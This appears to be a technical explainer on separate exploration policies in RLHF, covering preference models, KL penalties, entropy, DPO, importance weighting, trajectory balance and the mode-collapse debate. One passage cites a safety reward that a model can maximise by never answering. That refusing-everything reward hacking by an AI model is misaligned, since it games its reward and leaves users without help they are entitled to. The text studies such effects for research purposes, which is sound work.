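# Separate exploration policies in reinforcement learning from human feedback

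## How RLHF gathers its data, and the proposal to use a second policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and they used it to train OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. In online RLHF, the model keeps generating new responses during training, people compare them, and developers use each batch of comparisons for the next update. The same model therefore generates the responses that people compare and is the product that the developer wants to improve.

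These jobs pull in different directions. A product should give good answers reliably, whereas a source of training data is more useful if it also turns up answers whose quality nobody knows yet. The proposal for a separate exploration policy therefore uses two models. The explorer earns a reward for variety and generates the responses that people compare, and users never meet it. The deployed policy trains on those comparisons and goes to users. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a language model seen as a probability distribution: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$.)

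### One round of online RLHF

A round begins with a prompt, such as a request to explain inflation to a ten-year-old. The current policy produces two responses by random sampling, so they usually differ, and a person picks the better one. According to *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), raters are asked for a choice instead of a mark out of ten because they struggle to assign accurate absolute scores and find it easier to compare two responses.

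A training algorithm needs a number to maximise, and the usual way to get one from choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

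Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only the relative scores of responses to the same prompt.

The next step fits a reward model, normally another language model with a single number as its output, to the choices collected so far. With $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, training minimises

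$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. The reward model can then score any response, including responses that no person has judged, though nothing guarantees that those scores are right.

The policy update uses these scores. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

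The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before RLHF. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. If the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the penalty for that response is $\beta \log 8$, or about 0.2 points of reward when $\beta$ is 0.1. Some developers adjust $\beta$ during training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the divergence and used a controller to raise or lower $\beta$ to keep it there.

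Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a safety reward, which a model can maximise by never answering.

The next round then begins, with the updated policy generating the responses. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its online loop this way, with both responses coming from the current policy. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic and Meta ran such rounds about once a week. Meta already had 1.5 million open-source comparisons when it started the rounds for Llama 2.

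The offline alternative is to collect all the comparisons before training. But as training proceeds, the policy moves away from the responses that people judged. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's training runs, in which the policy came to give its responses, on average, more than $\exp(25)$ times the probability that the initial model gave them, a factor of about 70 billion. Even a very large sample from the initial model contains almost none of the responses such a policy writes, so the reward model scores text unlike anything in its training data.

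Many experiments depart from this loop in two ways. One is to use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the winning and losing responses. The other is to replace the human labeler with a model. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels at the scale they needed, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to choose the winning responses.

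### How a narrowing policy cuts off its own corrections

The entropy of a policy measures how widely it spreads probability over responses:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A policy that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 0.69, while one that gives the first answer 99% of the time and the second 1% has an entropy of 0.06. A prompt has too many possible responses to list, so papers commonly measure entropy one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), for example, averages the entropy of each next-token choice over the response and then over prompts.

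Entropy tends to fall as training proceeds, and part of that fall is harmless because it comes from the policy giving fewer wrong answers. Suppose a problem has $N$ possible answers, $K$ of them right, and the policy answers correctly with probability $C$. The highest-entropy policy with that success rate divides $C$ evenly among the right answers and $1-C$ evenly among the wrong ones. With ten right answers in a thousand, its entropy is 6.9 when it guesses blindly and 3.1 when it is right 90% of the time. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves more generally that, above the success rate of blind guessing, the maximum possible entropy falls as expected reward rises.

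A problem arises when the policy stops producing responses that nobody has evaluated. In the example of explaining inflation to a ten-year-old, suppose nearly all of the policy's responses define the word, one in a hundred tells a story about a lemonade stand, and people would prefer the story. Two independent samples contain exactly one story about 2% of the time, so a thousand comparisons include about twenty between a story and a definition. If an early, noisy reward model scores stories too low, the policy update makes them rarer. Once only one response in ten thousand is a story, a thousand comparisons contain an average of 0.2 such pairs, and the score stays too low because there is almost no data to correct it.

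If the reward model instead scored stories too high, the policy would produce more of them, people would compare them, and the next fit would lower the score. The loop therefore corrects overestimates far more readily than underestimates. In the extreme case, a policy that always gives the same response produces pairs of identical texts, and choosing between them provides no information.

Researchers describe what is missing as coverage: how well the collected data represent the responses that a good policy would give. A thousand comparisons between definitions cover definitions well and stories not at all. Xiong and colleagues make the idea exact for a reward model that is linear in a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ of the response. They add up the feature differences of all past pairs in a matrix,

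$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)^{\top},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant, and measure the uncertainty about a new pair by the length of its feature difference under $\Sigma^{-1}$. The result is large when the new pair differs in a way that past pairs did not. Let one feature be "tells a story", with the value 0 or 1, and let $\lambda$ be 1. With no past pair that differs in this feature, the uncertainty about a story-against-definition pair is 1. After twenty pairs that differ in this feature alone, it is about 0.22.

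*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls the ordinary practice "passive exploration", because the only source of novelty is the policy's randomness. The same weakness appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer and no human preferences are used. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that the common algorithms make no progress if the initial model almost never produces a correct answer. Researchers disagree, however, about how much passive exploration harms RLHF. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that the KL penalty keeps the best policy close enough to the reference model for plain sampling to suffice.

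### The proposal, step by step

The scheme puts a second policy at the point where the data come from.

1. Copy the reference model.
2. Train the copy as the explorer, with an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ in its objective.
3. Sample pairs of responses from the explorer.
4. Ask people which response in each pair they prefer.
5. Train the deployed policy on these preferences, with the usual KL penalty and without the entropy bonus.
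6. Repeat with new prompts.

In step 2 the explorer $\pi_E$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The explorer's objective has to keep the reward and the penalty, because entropy alone is highest for a model that emits random tokens, and people would learn nothing useful from comparing such outputs. No reward model exists before the first comparisons, so the first round needs either an older dataset to fit one or an explorer trained only on the bonus and the penalty.

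Step 5 can be done in two ways. The developer can fit a reward model to the explorer's pairs and use it to score responses that the deployed policy generates, or apply DPO, which trains the deployed policy directly on the explorer's text. The first approach is on-policy and the second is off-policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, define on-policy learning as learning from responses that the current model has just generated, and off-policy learning as learning from responses that came from elsewhere. "Online" and "offline" describe whether new data keep arriving during training. The explorer's comparisons are online but off-policy for the deployed policy, which can be confusing because online data in the ordinary loop are also on-policy or close to it.

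Step 6 does not specify which model the second explorer starts from. It could be a copy of the reference model or of the latest deployed policy. Starting from the deployed policy keeps the explorer near the responses that policy now gives.

Much of this has precedents. Xiong and colleagues collect each pair from two policies, a main agent that follows the best current estimate of the reward and an "enhancer" whose only purpose is to make the comparison informative. They point out that the enhancer's answers don't need to be good, which leaves a lot of freedom in choosing it. Their enhancer maximises the uncertainty defined above, relative to the main agent, rather than entropy, and a constraint keeps it from straying too far.

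The closest match to the six steps comes from RLVR. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) train an explorer with a novelty bonus (a reward for solutions unlike those it has produced before). They keep only its correct and well-formed solutions, fine-tune a separate student on them, and then train the student with a reward for correctness alone. The next round's explorers start from that student. They argue for separate networks because a reward for mathematics supervises only a small part of what a language model knows. If the pressure to be novel damages the rest, the reward will not reflect the damage, and further training will not repair it. Such damage is harmless in an explorer that is never deployed, as long as it stays out of the student's training data.

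Filtering out the explorer's bad outputs is easier in mathematics than in RLHF, because a program can discard every wrong solution before the student trains on it. In RLHF, if the explorer produces two bad responses, one of them still wins the comparison, and the labeller has spent time deciding which bad response is better. Human labels are expensive, so an explorer that explores too widely could easily leave the deployed policy with less useful data than plain sampling would.

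### Three choices that studies often run together

The proposal changes which policy samples the responses. Two other parts of the loop affect exploration, and a study can alter either without changing the sampler.

One is choosing which pairs to label. *AERO* (2026) samples twenty responses per prompt from the latest policy, which is the ordinary sampler, then decides which comparisons need an outside judge and which the method can label by itself. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats selection as a problem in experimental design. The ideal set of comparisons depends on the policy that training is supposed to find, so the method uses the reference model instead, on the grounds that the KL penalty will keep the final policy close to it. Good selection can make better use of rare responses already in the pool, but it cannot add kinds of response that the pool lacks.

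Other methods change what the trained policy maximises. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) adds an exploration bonus to the DPO objective of the policy under training. Several related methods use an optimism bonus, which raises the estimated reward of responses whose true reward is uncertain, so that the policy tries them and people can judge them. An entropy bonus in a single policy also changes the objective. Because the same network samples the data and goes to users, these bonuses change both the data and the product. If the product then improves or gets worse, researchers cannot tell from the experiment alone whether the wider data or the altered objective caused the change.

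The proposal changes only which policy samples the responses. Pair selection can stay random, and the deployed policy's objective is still reward minus a KL penalty. A clean test would hold both fixed, along with the number of labels, and compare pairs sampled from an explorer with pairs sampled from the deployed policy.

### What the scheme is supposed to improve

The most direct claim is that the explorer improves coverage. With the same number of labels, its response pairs should train a reward model that scores unfamiliar responses more accurately, which should in turn produce a deployed policy that people prefer. This may not happen if the extra variety consists of responses that no good policy would give.

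Supporters could also hope for better calibration, the agreement between the probability a model assigns to an answer and how often such answers are right. A calibrated model that gives 80% to each of a hundred answers is right on about eighty of them. The GPT-4 technical report showed poor calibration after RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* mentions this result, though the essay doubts whether RLHF narrows models more than other fine-tuning does. It is less obvious why a different sampler should fix the problem, since people choose the response they like better, and that choice doesn't require the model to give accurate probabilities.

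The remaining claim is that the proposal increases output diversity, meaning that the deployed policy's responses to the same prompt differ more from each other. Responses can differ in substance, as when ten requests for a story produce ten different plots, or only in wording, as when they produce one plot phrased ten ways. Entropy does not distinguish between the two, so an entropy bonus may produce mostly paraphrases. Step 5 also drops the bonus, so any diversity in the deployed policy's responses would have to come through the data.

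No known experiment runs all six steps with human preferences and an entropy-seeking explorer and then measures calibration. The evidence comes from studies that each test part of the proposal. Some vary the sampler but have no explorer, others add an entropy bonus to a single policy, and the experiments closest in structure to the proposal use a program instead of human judgement.

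## What the explorer's data can and cannot change in the deployed policy

The explorer never responds to users, so it can affect the product only through the data it generates. How much that data can change the deployed policy depends on the optimum of the policy's training objective. For the KL-penalised objective, this optimum can be derived exactly.

### Where the deployed policy is heading

Take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

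$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

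The objective now equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. $Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi$ matches $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

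The ratio of two responses' probabilities equals their ratio under the reference model times $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies this ratio by about 22,000.

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains only the reference model, the reward $r$ and $\beta$, so for a given reward, $\pi^*$ does not depend on which model wrote the responses that people compared. The explorer's data can still change the estimate of $r$ or how close training comes to $\pi^*$.

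The result depends on the penalty. In a training run of the OLMo-2-7B model that Lambert presents in the RLHF Book's lecture, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is zero and a program checks the answers. All correct answers then receive the same reward, so any mixture of them is optimal. The mixture the policy learns depends on the path training takes, and therefore on the data.

### The explorer's own optimum

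Adding an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ changes the calculation only slightly. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi_E$, so the explorer's objective becomes

$$-(\alpha+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\Big[\log\pi_E(y)-\frac{\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\Big]$$

and by the same argument its optimum is

$$\pi_E^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\,e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

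With the bonus, the explorer divides the reward by $\alpha+\beta$ instead of $\beta$, so the reward has less influence. The explorer also raises the reference model's probabilities to a power below one, which brings them closer together.

That flattening is dangerous in long texts. Imagine a reference model that at every step gives 99.9% of its probability to ten equally sensible tokens and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over 50,000 senseless ones. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 0.1, and if every response gets the same reward, the explorer picks a senseless token 99.9% of the time. Each senseless token is still unlikely, but there are 50,000 of them. Even with $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, about 69% of the explorer's tokens are senseless. A reward model that scores nonsense very low would help, but cancelling the effect over 200 tokens at $\alpha=0.9$ would take a gap of roughly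 1,400 points between sensible and senseless responses. A usable explorer for long responses therefore needs a much smaller bonus, or one that rewards variety only among plausible responses.

### One prompt with three possible responses

With only three possible responses there is no such crowd of senseless ones, and a large bonus is harmless. Let the reference model give A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. People would score A and B at 1 and C at 2, but an early reward model has C at 0 by mistake. With $\beta=0.1$ for both policies and $\alpha=0.9$ for the explorer, the two formulas give these probabilities (entropy is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms):

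| Policy | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Deployed policy, with C wrongly at 0 | 0.737 | 0.263 | 0.0000024 | 0.58 |
| Explorer, with C wrongly at 0 | 0.458 | 0.413 | 0.129 | 0.99 |
| Deployed policy, once C's reward is known to be 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.999 | 0.007 |
| Deployed policy, had C's reward turned out to be 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

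A batch of forty draws from the deployed policy contains C about once in ten thousand batches, while a batch of the same size from the explorer contains it 99.6% of the time and so exposes the mistake about C almost immediately. Forty draws from the untouched reference model would contain C 87% of the time, with no extra training. An experiment that compares the explorer only with the current deployed policy could therefore make the entropy bonus appear responsible for a gain that sampling from the reference model would also have produced.

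The explorer finds C, as intended, and the deployed policy's entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.007. If C were exactly as good as A and B, finding it would raise the entropy to 0.75. Wider coverage can therefore lower or raise the deployed policy's diversity, depending on what the explorer finds. Entropy rises most when C's reward is between these two cases, at about 1.24. The deployed policy then gives C about 36% of its probability and has an entropy of 1.02.

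A reward gap of one point means that people prefer C to A only 73% of the time. But the deployed policy gives C almost always, so the 27% who would have picked A almost never see it. This happens because a small $\beta$ turns a moderate preference into near certainty, which the explorer cannot fix.

### Noisy labels and overconfident answers

Finding C is easier than learning its reward. The explorer's forty draws make twenty pairs, of which four or five on average compare C with another response. If C is really as good as A and B, it still wins at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time by chance. Four wins and a loss fit a reward gap of $\log 4$, or about 1.4 points, and the deployed policy would then give C 99.998% of its probability. Three wins would give C about 75%, and two wins less than 0.1%. Equal rewards should leave the reference proportions unchanged, but no result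 from five comparisons does so. Estimating the gap to within 0.1, the size of $\beta$, takes about 400 comparisons. A real reward model needs fewer per prompt because it also learns from similar prompts, but the small $\beta$ still amplifies any error in the estimated gap.

The explorer can also help correct an overestimate, which ordinary sampling does only while the deployed policy still produces the alternatives. After the lucky streak, only about one in 28,000 pairs sampled from the deployed policy would compare C with another response, so its data could hardly ever expose the overestimate. The explorer would still write C only 62% of the time, and nearly half of its pairs would compare C with A or B.

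Calibration is harder to improve with the explorer's data. Suppose that, on many similar questions, the reference model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, and that these are also the chances of each being right. Human raters always choose the right answer. A reward model with no more information than the reference model can learn only that the first answer wins 70% of comparisons, which is a reward gap of 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy then gives the first answer at odds of about 11,000 to one, though that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Even with $\beta=1$, the policy gives it 84% of the time. The explorer cannot fix this overconfidence, because the reward estimate is already as accurate as the model's information allows. More data could add facts to the model and make it right more often, but the objective would still make the policy overconfident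 on any questions that remained uncertain.

### Reward models and DPO

All of this assumes that training reaches $\pi^*$. Whether it does depends on how the developer uses the explorer's data, especially when the deployed policy has almost stopped producing C.

If the developer fits a reward model to the explorer's pairs and then runs on-policy reinforcement learning, the deployed policy learns only from its own samples. The reward model may score C correctly at 2, but a policy that gives C 2.4 times in a million needs about 420,000 samples to produce it once. Until then, the update cannot reinforce C. For this route at least, the deployed policy should therefore restart each round from the reference model, which gives C 5% of the time.

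The reward model also has to be accurate on the text that the deployed policy writes. If the explorer's responses are very different from that text, few of the labels cover it, and the deployed policy can drift into text that the reward model scores wrongly. Labeling some pairs from the deployed policy as well would guard against this, but it would leave fewer labels for the explorer's responses.

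DPO, which trains directly on the compared pairs, avoids the wait for a lucky sample. Its loss comes from solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown $\beta\log Z$ cancels. Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss:

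$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)\Big]$$

When response C beats response A in a pair, the gradient directly raises the log-probability of C, however rarely the deployed policy produces it. The explorer determines which pairs the loss is averaged over, but with unlimited data on every pair and a flexible enough policy, this doesn't change which policy minimizes the loss.

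With limited data, the explorer's choice of responses affects the deployed policy. The loss compares only the responses in a pair and puts no limit on how much probability goes to responses outside the data. If every pair contains A and B, a policy that gives them 0.737 and 0.263 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.0737 and 0.0263 and puts the remaining 90% on C, which nobody has judged. The explorer's pairs provide feedback on the responses it writes, but may leave out responses that only the deployed policy writes. According to Zhao and colleagues, online preference optimisation brings the feedback closer to what the learner itself generates. An explorer loses part of that benefit because its data, though fresh, come from a different model.

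### Imitation

The developer could instead keep the explorer's good responses and train the deployed policy to imitate them, as Punjwani and Goldblum do before their student's reinforcement learning. Imitation reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so the deployed policy moves towards the distribution of the explorer's filtered responses.

In the three-response example, suppose the developer trains the deployed policy to copy the winner of each explorer pair. When C's reward is 2, C makes up 18% of the winners, so the policy gives C 18% of the time, compared with 99.9% at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If all three responses are equally good, the policy gives them 46%, 41% and 13% of the time, as the explorer does. Imitation is the most direct way to carry the explorer's variety into the deployed policy, but one round of it reflects people's preferences only weakly and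 also copies any bad response that beat a worse one.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a model's ability to reach a useful opening and its ability to choose good next tokens from there; it needs both. Imitation teaches the deployed policy how to continue from the explorer's openings. But if, during a long response, the deployed policy makes a small mistake that the explorer never made, the data contain no example of how to recover.

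### Importance weights

Importance weights correct for drawing samples from the explorer instead of the deployed policy. Each response counts in proportion to $\pi(y)/\pi_E(y)$, so it counts less if the explorer produces it more often than the deployed policy does. The weighted average over the explorer's samples then equals the average over the deployed policy's samples.

The weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the deployed policy assigns each token a probability only 5% higher than the explorer does, a response of 200 tokens gets a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. A few responses can therefore dominate the batch, making the update depend heavily on which responses were sampled. Applying the ratios token by token avoids these extreme weights, but it does not correct for the fact that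 the explorer also wrote the text before each token.

Even a perfect importance-weight correction would discard nearly everything the explorer found, which is a worse problem than the noise. The correction makes the average update the same as if the deployed policy had sampled the data, and the deployed policy almost never samples C. When the deployed policy gives C a probability of 2.4 in a million and the explorer gives it 0.129, C's importance weight is about 0.00002.

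*RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares practical ways to use old samples in GRPO, a popular RLVR algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt and clips large changes in probability. If the developer treats old samples as if the current policy had generated them, the update is biased. If the developer instead clips the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the sample, clipping happens more often and keeps the new policy close to that older, usually worse one. The paper's method splits this ratio into two factors. The first corrects for the policy that generated the sample, and the second compares the new policy with its own previous version. Only the second is clipped.

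This would at least stop an explorer from acting as an anchor. But Mao and colleagues replay responses from recent versions of the same policy, and they prove that the most two versions can differ grows in proportion to the number of updates between them. No such limit applies to an explorer whose training pushes it away from the deployed policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) lists cruder fixes, such as discarding responses that are too far off-policy. It notes that DeepSeek-V3.2's training deletes samples to which the current policy assigns low probability. That may be sensible for stale data, but applied to an explorer's output it would delete C.

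### Trajectory balance and other regression losses

Another option is to treat the formula for $\pi^*$ as an equation that every response should satisfy, and penalise the error. Taking logarithms and squaring the mismatch gives the trajectory balance loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{TB}}(y)=\Big(\log Z+\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

If the loss is zero for every response, the policy is $\pi^*$. The samples can therefore come from any policy that gives every response nonzero probability, without importance weights. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) estimates $\log Z$ by averaging $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-\log\pi_\theta+r/\beta$ over several responses to the prompt. At the optimum this quantity equals $\log Z$ for every response, so the average is correct whichever responses are sampled.

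Suppose the reward model now scores C correctly at 2, and the deployed policy still has its old probabilities. The quantity is about 10 for A and B and about 30 for C, because C's reward has risen by two points and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each time the explorer supplies C, the loss pushes C's log-probability up strongly relative to the others. The importance-weighted update would have given the same sample almost no weight. In theory, then, trajectory balance suits separate policies unusually well.

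The loss has practical weaknesses. It needs a score for every response, so a developer with human comparisons still has to fit a reward model first. A real network cannot satisfy the equation for every possible text, and training reduces only the errors on sampled responses. If the explorer writes text very unlike the deployed policy's, much of the training goes toward reducing errors on responses that users will never see.

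Bartoldson and colleagues do not test that situation. They separate the machines that generate text from the machine that trains, mainly for speed, and their "searchers" are delayed copies of the policy in training. With 16 graphics processors, 15 search and one trains. The searchers store responses in a shared pool. The trainer switches between using the most recent responses and selecting responses by reward, because training only on high-reward responses can reduce diversity. They tested this on school mathematics, on finding prompts that draw harmful answers from a model, and on summarising Reddit posts with a reward model trained on human preferences. They report training at least four times faster, with performance comparable to or better than existing methods. These results show that the loss still works with somewhat old data. They leave more varied searching, such as random sampling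 temperatures, to future work.

Ritter and colleagues use a similar squared loss, but their KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model that generated the samples instead of the original reference model. Their optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{sampler}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it depends on the sampler. If the sampler were an explorer and all three responses had equal rewards, the deployed policy would end up with the explorer's probabilities of 46%, 41% and 13%. A developer might want that extra variety, but the penalty would also keep the policy close to any senseless text in the explorer's distribution, and only the reward could remove it.

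In the experiments, the sampler was an earlier copy of the trained policy, up to 400 updates old. The method beat GRPO with importance weights on three mathematics competitions, and on a coding benchmark it matched a published model while generating about a third as many training samples. It also kept entropy from collapsing. Learning from an old copy is a much easier test than learning from a model deliberately trained to be different, so these results support off-policy training in general more than they support using a separate exploration policy.

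### Is a narrow deployed policy a fault?

The three-response example ended with 99.9% of the probability on the best response. Researchers disagree about whether to call that a failure, and they argued about it in the comments on Korbak's blog post based on the 2022 paper.

Korbak criticises plain reward maximisation without a KL penalty. The optimal policy under that objective puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if exploration samples evenly from all possible texts. The collapse therefore does not come from a lack of exploration. In a reply collected with his other posts and comments in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, he grants that poor exploration can make collapse worse, but argues that "the optimal policy itself is the problem". He credits the KL penalty with preserving diversity because it makes the training target a distribution instead of a single best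 text.

The penalty protects diversity less than this suggests. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that under common settings, namely a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum of the penalised objective also concentrates on one high-reward region, whichever algorithm is used. In the three-response example, a weak penalty lets C dominate when its reward is higher. When rewards are equal, A stays 2.8 times as likely as B, because the objective only preserves the reference model's ratio. If the reference model had favoured A over B by a thousand to one, the deployed policy would too, and it would almost never produce B, although people like B just as much.

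A commenter under Korbak's post doubts that low entropy is bad. They argue that the best action is not random, so a model should usually give the output that looks best in light of what it knows, and its entropy should often go to zero. If people want ten different attempts at a problem, the reward should favor variety, for example by rewarding an attempt for succeeding where the previous ones failed. Staying close to web text is only a shortcut to that variety. The commenter values the KL penalty mostly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

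Korbak answers that nobody should trust a reward model blindly. Web text already reflects much of what people know and value, and a prior based on it limits the harm when the reward is wrong. He thinks the disagreement comes down to whether a language model should act as a decision-maker or as a model of a distribution of texts. He concedes that for a decision-maker, staying close to the original distribution may be only a means to an end.

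On Korbak's view, a separate explorer cannot preserve the deployed policy's diversity. It improves the estimate of the reward, but the deployed policy still moves toward the same kind of narrow optimum. On the commenter's view, the KL penalty serves partly to keep the policy exploring, so an explorer can take over that job and the deployed policy can settle on the best answer. The penalty still has another job, because a deployed policy that changes quickly can start producing outputs that its reward model scores inaccurately, whichever policy gathered the comparisons. Adding an explorer therefore does not justify setting $\beta$ to zero.

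*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* instead attributes the problem to update rules that keep reinforcing a response after its reward is no longer a surprise. The post proposes a rule that adds each reward to the initial model's log-probabilities only once, so the policy stays mixed even with infinite exploration. The resulting policy has the same form as $\pi^*$ with $\beta=1$. In the three-response example, it would give C only about 13% of the time when C's reward is 2. A commenter on the post objects that a model should be nearly greedy once it can identify the best answer with confidence. The separate-explorer proposal is consistent with this, because the explorer stays varied while the rewards are uncertain and the deployed policy commits to the best answer. A developer who wants the deployed policy to offer several good answers has to change its objective, because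 better data will not produce that variety.

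## Proofs about which policy should sample the comparisons

In the three-response example, nobody can learn that C is the best answer until people have compared it with another response. Several groups have proved results about how the number of comparisons needed depends on the sampler. They mostly assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward belongs to a known family of candidates, and that the developer can find the exact optimum of the training objective in every round. Nobody can find that optimum with a real language model, so the theorems describe an ideal version of each method.

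The results bound either regret or sample complexity. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected true reward minus its KL penalty, and let $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$ be the gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and $\pi$. Regret is the sum of this gap over all $T$ rounds of training. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to bring the gap below a target $\varepsilon$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average gap falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If regret grows like $\log T$, halving the average gap takes only a little more than twice as many.

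### A main agent and an enhancer

The closest formal ancestor of the proposal is the scheme by Xiong and colleagues, in which a main agent and an enhancer each supply one response to every pair. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. In each round the developer fits the weights to all past comparisons, and the main agent $\pi_1$ becomes the optimal policy for the fitted reward. The enhancer $\pi_2$ is the policy whose average features $\bar\phi$ differ from the main agent's in the most uncertain direction, subject to a limit:

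$$\max_{\pi_2}\ \|\bar\phi(\pi_2)-\bar\phi(\pi_1)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_1)\ \le\ b\,\|\bar\phi(\pi_2)-\bar\phi(\pi_1)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

The left side of the limit is the penalty for moving away from the main agent, and the right side is the information the move could bring. The constant $b$ comes from statistical theory and is just large enough that the true optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the limit with high probability.

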